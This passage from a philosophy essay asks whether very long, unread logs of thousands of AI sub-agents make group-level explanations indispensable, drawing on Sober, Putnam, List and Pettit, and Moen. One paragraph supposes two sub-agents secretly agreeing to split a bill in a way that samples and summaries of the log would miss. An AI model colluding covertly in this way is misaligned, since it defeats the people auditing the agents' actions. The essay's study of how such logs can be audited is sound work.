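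The first example is the actor–critic method in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims directly at reward, but together they choose the action that produces the most reward, and they choose a different one when the rewards change. A model of the program as a single reward-seeking agent makes the same predictions but leaves out the critic.

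Members that share a goal do not always form a collective agent. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would always take the 2 points. Investigators could test a group of AI agents by setting up a similar situation, in which the members can do better only by changing together.

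Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be collective agents in any interesting sense. Under certain technical conditions, if each member would follow the same policy whatever changed around it, the group cannot respond to change as an agent would. By this result, sub-agents that all follow fixed scripts would not form a group agent, however neatly their work fits together.

A simulation designed to measure degrees of collective agency had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much pollution to allow, and interventions such as taxes changed individual citizens' preferences. A model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels in 500 test cases, and was compared with a baseline that ignored the interventions.

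| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Maximises the total welfare of its citizens | 95.0% lower |
| Takes the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| Follows a citizen picked at random | 9.3% higher |

Treating a country as an agent works well when its decisions respond to its citizens' preferences in a regular way, but fails when the person in charge keeps changing. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of the theory, with deliberately simple assumptions.

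This definition comes closest to justifying a group-level explanation, but it only establishes when such an explanation is accurate, not when it is necessary. The detailed model of the citizens predicts at least as well. In the case with the lowest error, the country's preferences are the sum of its citizens' preferences. List and Pettit argue for group agency from cases where such direct aggregation fails, and Moen would call the country a useful fiction. The definition still counts the country as a collective agent, so an individualist can accept the result without giving up individualism.

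The simulation also shows that a short summary can depend on a much larger procedure for connecting it to the details. The model of the countries needs only ten numbers, two for each country, compared with 3,000 for the citizens' preferences. But to find out how an intervention on the citizens changes a country's preferences, Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network that takes 1,000 inputs and, judging by the size of its layers, has about 260,000 adjustable numbers. Adding up preferences would do the same job when a country maximises total welfare, so the network is sometimes much larger than necessary. Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes judging patterns by how complex this kind of procedure has to be. On his account, a system fits a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's physical states into the pattern.

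The sentence "the group believed its money would lapse" is short, but someone has to establish from the transcripts what the group believed. If a simple rule can do this, such as counting how many sub-agents repeat the notice, the sentence is mostly a convenient way to report the count. If only a judge model that has read all 600 million tokens can do it, the director has no short way to derive the sentence from the transcripts. The company could still test the sentence by rerunning part of the year without 100 of the sub-agents and checking whether the others spend more.

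## Does an unreadable record count against the individualist?

A company can keep a complete record of what 2,000 sub-agents did without anyone ever reading it. A critic could use this fact to argue against the dispensability claim. Watkins, Railton and Hardwig wrote long before such records existed, so the argument below is a reconstruction from positions in the debates about explanation and knowledge.

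1. A full explanation of what a group did exists only if someone has it.
2. To have an explanation drawn from individual agents' records, someone must check the relevant parts of those records.
3. When the record is very long, nobody can check those parts.
4. Random samples and summaries by models do not make up for the missing checks.

Therefore, the existence of the record does not show that anyone has explained what the group did.

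This conclusion is modest and does not depend on the length of the record. If nobody has opened three transcripts, nobody has checked them, so their existence shows no more than the existence of 2,000 unopened ones would. Length matters only for the stronger conclusion that nobody has the explanation or can get it. An individualist can easily accept the modest conclusion but has more reason to resist the stronger one.

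### Explaining in principle and in practice

An individualist may hold that an explanation can exist even if nobody has it. Reductionists similarly hold that physics can explain every event that psychology or economics can explain. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, notes that "can" here means "can in principle", and adds that refuting reducibility in practice takes only a look at present-day science, not a philosophical argument. The individualist can likewise say that someone could in principle work out the cause of the overspend from the unread log, even though nobody has.

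The usual definition of the dispute allows this reply. In *Holism, Emergence and the Crucial Distinction*, Zahle describes holist explanations as dispensable if individualist ones "are able to do their explanatory job". Individualist explanations can meet this condition even if nobody has produced them.

Individualists would give up too much if they claimed only that individual facts determine social facts. In *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism*, Kincaid (1986) argued that even if individual facts fix all the social facts, it does not follow that a theory about individuals can fully explain them. Tuomela replied in *Methodological Individualism and Explanation* that an individualist can explain social matters by reinterpreting the language used to describe them. In *Eliminativism and Methodological Individualism*, Kincaid answered that the proposed reinterpretations either keep the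 social terms or run into multiple realization, where the same social fact can rest on many different sets of individual facts. For example, a group can go over budget through two large payments or 2,000 small ones, and no short list covers every way of doing it.

How much this matters depends on what individualists are allowed to mention in their descriptions. Zahle (2003), in *The individualism-holism debate on intertheoretic reduction and the argument from multiple realization*, finds that the argument fails to establish the holists' conclusion on a plausible version of individualism. The argument is also weaker against explanations of single events than against explanations of general laws. The company wants to know why one group overspent in one year, and it can find out without defining overspending for every possible group.

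Derivability is therefore the individualist's best position, because it is no objection to it that humans read slowly. But it gives little practical guidance, since a finance director who needs an explanation this month cannot use one that would take 16 years to derive.

Sober's account of what a complete lower-level description would achieve makes the difference between the two standards exact. He is writing about physics, but the same reasoning applies to agents. Let *I* be every fact about the individual agents at one time, *G* every fact about the group at that time, and *L* some later event. If *I* determines *G*, then

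Pr(*L* | *I* and *G*) = Pr(*L* | *I*)

A reader who knew all of *I* would gain nothing from also learning *G*. A real reader knows only a small part of *I*, labelled *K* here. Because *K* usually does not determine *G*, Pr(*L* | *K* and *G*) can differ from Pr(*L* | *K*). A director who has read 60 transcripts and then learns that the group had spent €2.5 million by August should probably raise her estimate of the chance of an overspend. That total is a useful fact about the group, but it involves no group beliefs, and no individualist would object to it.

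### Putnam's peg

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued that deriving an event is not enough to explain it. His example is a board with a round hole one inch across and a one-inch square hole. A 15/16-inch cubical peg goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. In theory, someone could deduce this from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* reports Putnam's view that this deduction would not explain the result, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and not bury them in irrelevant information.

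Putnam also quoted with approval Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation still holds when its assumptions change slightly. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Garfinkel considers a rabbit eaten by a fox. The rabbit passed close to that fox at a particular moment, but if it had taken another path, another fox would probably have caught it. The large number of foxes is therefore a better explanation of the rabbit's death than its passing close to that one. Similarly, the company's limits added up to €3.6 million on a budget of €3 million, which helps explain the overspend whichever caterers the sub-agents chose.

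Lugg replies that deducing the peg's behaviour from its particles might still explain it, though not in a revealing way. He adds that reduction requires derivability, not explanation in Putnam's demanding sense. Sober also thinks that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. He contrasts the particle account with saying that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green, since the particles causally influence the result and the colour does not.

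Details can also be valuable. In Sober's example, cigarette smoke might contain one of two carcinogens, each with its own probability of causing cancer and its own typical tumour. A doctor who knew only that the patient smoked would miss information that could affect treatment.

The same can happen with groups of agents. Suppose that a company has seen many groups hurry to spend money they thought would lapse. In half of these groups, the mistake came from the orchestrator's instructions, and a correction from the orchestrator stopped the extra spending 90% of the time. In the other half, the claim spread among sub-agents, and the same correction worked 40% of the time. Someone who knows only that "the group believed its money would lapse" should expect a correction to work with probability

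0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

This is right on average but wrong for both kinds of group. The individual records would tell the company which kind it has.

Sober concludes that generality and depth are separate virtues, and that choosing between two true explanations is partly a matter of taste. In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross objects that his set-up leaves out important aspects of multiple realizability. When she includes them, she finds that multiple realizability is connected with a common kind of causal complexity in biology that does cause problems for reductive explanation.

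Even if Putnam is right, his example gives limited support to the view that groups can be agents. The peg's shape is a property of the whole peg and explains what the particles' positions do not, but nobody concludes that the peg has beliefs.

### Finding the parts that matter

Putnam's view is also a problem for a critic who argues from unreadable records. If a good explanation leaves out irrelevant detail, a person can have the explanation without reading that detail. The budget, the limits, the orchestrator's prediction and the false notice may be enough to explain the overspend, and describing them might take a page.

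The argument depends on the claim that nobody can check the relevant parts of a record, which is stronger than the claim that nobody can check all of it. The stronger claim is true only if there are too many relevant parts to check or people cannot find them.

The critic can answer that people cannot know which parts are relevant until they have looked at the others. This is a serious reply, but it is more about the evidence for an explanation than the explanation itself. Sober insists on separating the two because a why-question may ask either for a cause or for grounds to believe something. A page about the notice could be a correct explanation even if confirming it took years.

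Engineers can also find out what mattered by experiment. Suppose they rerun 100 randomly chosen sub-agents with the notice and another 100 without it, and those with the notice spend €300 more on average. If spending has a standard deviation of €200, the standard error of the difference is about €28, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The engineers would have good evidence that the notice raised spending without reading more than a few lines of the log.

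If the engineers rerun each sub-agent separately and keep the other agents' messages fixed, they will miss effects that pass from one agent to the next. Rerunning the whole group would capture those effects but might cost as much as the original year's run. Neither method would show that the notice was the only cause. The engineers must also be able to run the model, and the July investigators could not run the one behind most of the attack.

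### If better readers arrive

A person would have to read about 790 times as fast as usual to get through the sub-agents' 600 million tokens in a 40-hour week. OpenAI's models could process that much text in 90 seconds at the highest rate the company gave the July investigators. The models might still misunderstand it, as they misunderstood parts of the July record, but later models may make fewer mistakes.

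The premise that nobody can check the record may therefore be true only for a time. Sober makes a similar point about multiple realization. Some opponents of reductionism say the list of physical states that could underlie a mental state is open-ended. Sober replies that if they mean only that scientists do not yet know the whole list, this has no bearing on what is reducible in principle.

Imagine two companies with identical groups of agents and identical logs. One can use a model to produce an accurate explanation of its log, which people can check step by step. The other has no such model, so it has more use for rough descriptions of the whole group. But it would be strange to conclude that only its group has beliefs, since the companies differ only in the software they use to read the logs.

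The critic can avoid this result by limiting the claim to particular people at a given time, as Humphreys does when he defines opacity. "Nobody at the company can explain the overspend from the log this year" could be true, and an auditor who has to sign a statement this year needs to know it. But the auditor can't learn from it what kind of thing the group is. Better readers may not solve the auditor's problem either, because the groups may be producing longer and more difficult records by the time those readers arrive.

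### Explaining from partial evidence

People regularly explain events without examining everything that might be relevant. A historian of an election reads some letters, newspapers and surveys, but cannot interview most of the voters. Sober, following the philosopher Carl Hempel, grants that such accounts may deserve to be called "explanation sketches" because they fall short of an ideally complete explanation. He still counts them among the many accounts that science provides for the same event, at different levels and in different amounts of detail.

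This reveals a problem with the word "full" in the reconstructed argument. If a full explanation requires someone to check everything relevant and rule out every other cause, samples and summaries cannot provide one. But by that standard nobody has fully explained any election, so the problem is not specific to groups of AI agents. Without the word, the argument is more interesting, but its claim that samples and summaries never suffice is false. A random sample can establish how many sub-agents spent their entire limit. A search program can list who received the notice and what each recipient paid, which gives evidence about all 2,000 agents without anyone reading their transcripts.

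Other questions are harder to answer without reading the full record. If two sub-agents secretly agreed to split a bill, a sample would probably miss the agreement and a summary might omit it. The critic then has a stronger case, if nobody knows what to search for. Whether an unread record prevents explanation therefore depends on the question. A company may be able to explain its total spending without knowing about the agreement.

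### From an unread record to an indispensable group

Suppose that for some question the critic is right, and nobody can get an answer from the individual records. It may seem to follow that people need an explanation in terms of the group. That step requires a further premise:

People can establish a group-level explanation without checking the individual records, and no explanation about individuals that they could establish would explain the same thing.

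Both parts can fail. The main evidence that the group believed its money would lapse is usually in the same log. If nobody can check what 2,000 sub-agents wrote about the notice, it is hard to see how anyone could check what they collectively believed. Evidence from outside the log would help, such as bank records showing that the remaining sub-agents bought more whenever some dropped out.

The claim that no explanation about individuals would serve the same purpose is also doubtful. "Sub-agents that read the notice spent €300 more" is as short as any sentence about the group's beliefs, and a program can check it.

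Moen finds a comparable condition in Dennett's work. According to Dennett, treating something as an agent is justified only if it gives predictive power that no other strategy can provide. He distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a chess computer's moves from its components and the laws of nature, which would be extremely laborious. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the machine will work as designed, so that pressing a key puts the corresponding letter on the screen. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and predicts its move by looking for a good one.

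As List and Pettit and Moen all use the term, taking the physical stance toward a group means looking at its members. When a very long log makes this impractical, the design stance is still available, as well as the intentional stance. Someone who knows that the software allows 2,000 purchases of up to €1,800 each can work out that the group may spend as much as €3.6 million, without reading any transcripts or supposing that the group wants anything.

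"Indispensable" is also ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's classification, strong methodological holists hold that social scientists should offer only holist explanations. The length of a log cannot support this view, because individual records do explain some events, including the €300 overspend in the original workshop. More moderate holists want both kinds of explanation, and they have better arguments than the length of a log. *Why be a methodological individualist?* (Zahle and Kincaid, 2019) examines arguments for individualism from causation, explanatory depth, agency and normativity, and finds no convincing reason to think that individualist explanations must always be superior. If this is right, a holist explanation can sometimes be as good as an individualist one even when everyone has read the whole log.

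Frank Jackson and Pettit defended a similar tolerance in 1992 under the name "explanatory ecumenism". They argued that higher-level and lower-level explanations provide complementary information, and that which one to use depends on a person's purpose. Moen does not dispute this in general, but he doubts that ascribing beliefs to a group reliably provides relevant information.

### Three test cases

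If unreadable records made group agents indispensable, unreadability and group agency should occur together. Three cases suggest they do not. The reading times in the table assume ordinary prose, and the 10,000 agents in the second row have transcripts of 300,000 tokens each.

| Case | Length of record | Time for one person to read it | Plausible group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 10 million tokens | 13 working weeks | No |
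| 10,000 agents with unrelated tasks | 3 billion tokens | 79 working years | No |
| A committee of three agents | 2 pages | About 4 minutes | Perhaps |

The single agent is not a group. A determined reader might finish its transcript in 13 weeks, so the record is not strictly unreadable. But if the agent produced 10 billion tokens, one person would need about 263 working years to read them, and the agent would still not be a group. A short summary might say that it abandoned one design because it believed another would run faster. Watkins would accept that explanation because it mentions only an individual's beliefs and aims.

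The 10,000 unrelated agents might each be booking a flight for a different customer. They exchange no messages and share no task. Suppose 600 of them fail on the same day because an airline's website is down. Nobody could read all the transcripts in time, but a random sample of 49 would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and that failure's error message could point to the cause. "The website was down" explains all 600 failures without referring to a group agent, and it is the kind of short, general explanation that Putnam and Garfinkel recommend.

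The committee again has to judge whether a hall is large enough and free, and therefore suitable. It uses a version of the premise-based procedure that Moen takes from Dietrich and List, in which members decide different questions according to their expertise. A decides whether the hall is large enough, while B and C decide whether it is free.

| | Large enough | Free on the day | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
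| Agent A | Yes | No | No |
| Agent B | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Group | Yes (decided by A) | Yes (decided by B and C) | Yes |

The group books a hall that all three members consider unsuitable. Someone who believes in group agents can point to a judgement that belongs to the group and to none of its members. Moen draws the opposite lesson, because a person who treated the group as an agent would find the booking baffling until they examined how its members voted. Both sides can read the two pages in full and still disagree.

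A short log may even make it easier to judge whether the committee is an agent. List and Pettit accept that a group agent needs a structure that makes it rational for members to report their judgements honestly. They show that this holds if the group decides each proposition independently and if more support for a proposition can never cause the group to reject it. Moen objects that questions are often connected, and that List and Pettit's other solution, persuading members to care about different questions, relies on an idealised view of people. Someone reading two pages of votes and reasoning could look for signs that B had voted against its own beliefs, but those signs would be easy to miss in two million pages.

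A record's length depends mainly on how much the agents write, whereas group agency depends on how their judgements and actions combine. If the same three agents deliberated for a year before casting the same votes, nobody could read their whole log, but the committee would be no more of an agent.

### Neurons and persons

The same reasoning applies to human brains. If each of a brain's roughly 86 billion neurons fired once a second, a day's record would contain about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ firings. Someone who read each firing as quickly as a token of prose would need nearly 200 million working years to finish. By the reconstructed argument, such a record would not show that anyone had explained why the brain's owner went out to buy milk. That seems correct, and even a committed reductionist could agree.

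However, whether people have beliefs and desires does not depend on whether anyone can read their neurons. If a machine could one day read them all in a minute, "she went out because she wanted milk" would still be a good explanation. By Sober's reasoning, a complete physics would give no reason to reject psychological claims that already have good evidence, because the two kinds of explanation need not compete.

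Philosophers who defend psychology against reduction have usually relied instead on multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems, perhaps one made of neurons and another of silicon chips, could have the same mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it was a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states. It concerns how many kinds of system could have the same state, not how long it would take to describe one of them. For example, the three-member committee can reach the same judgement through several combinations of votes, although its log fills only two pages.

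Moen, who rejects List and Pettit's comparison of group members with neurons, also considers whether a person might contain strategic agents. In his example, Linda rejects strong evidence about global warming because she does not want to consume less. She would resemble a group whose members vote dishonestly only if agents inside her accepted the evidence and misreported it. Moen finds no such agents in the economist Thomas Schelling's work on self-control. Richard Thaler and H. M. Shefrin describe a person as a farsighted planner and several short-sighted doers, but Moen takes this as a model of the whole person's strategies.

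Rovane (2014) draws the boundary differently. She argues that an agent's rational unity always results from effort and will, and that it can arise in a group, in a whole human life or in parts of one. If she is right, the number of agents in a human body is not fixed in advance. The boundary is not fixed for AI systems either. The research run analysed with Transect counts as the work of one agent, although its sub-agents generated most of the text. Someone who counted each sub-agent separately would call it the work of a group, but that would not make the record easier or harder to read.

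An individualist can still treat persons and groups differently. When we explain a person's trip to the shop by their beliefs and desires, we use terms that don't appear in a record of their neurons firing. Moving from agents to a group requires no such new kind of term, because each agent's transcript already contains something like reasons. This fits Weber's view that only individuals have motives, and individualists can use it to justify stopping at persons without appealing to reading speed.

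Individualists cannot reject every account that rests on an unread record, because their own accounts rest on one too. If an individualist says a sub-agent bought something because it believed money would lapse, that explanation leaves out the computation behind every token of the sub-agent's transcript, which nobody has examined.
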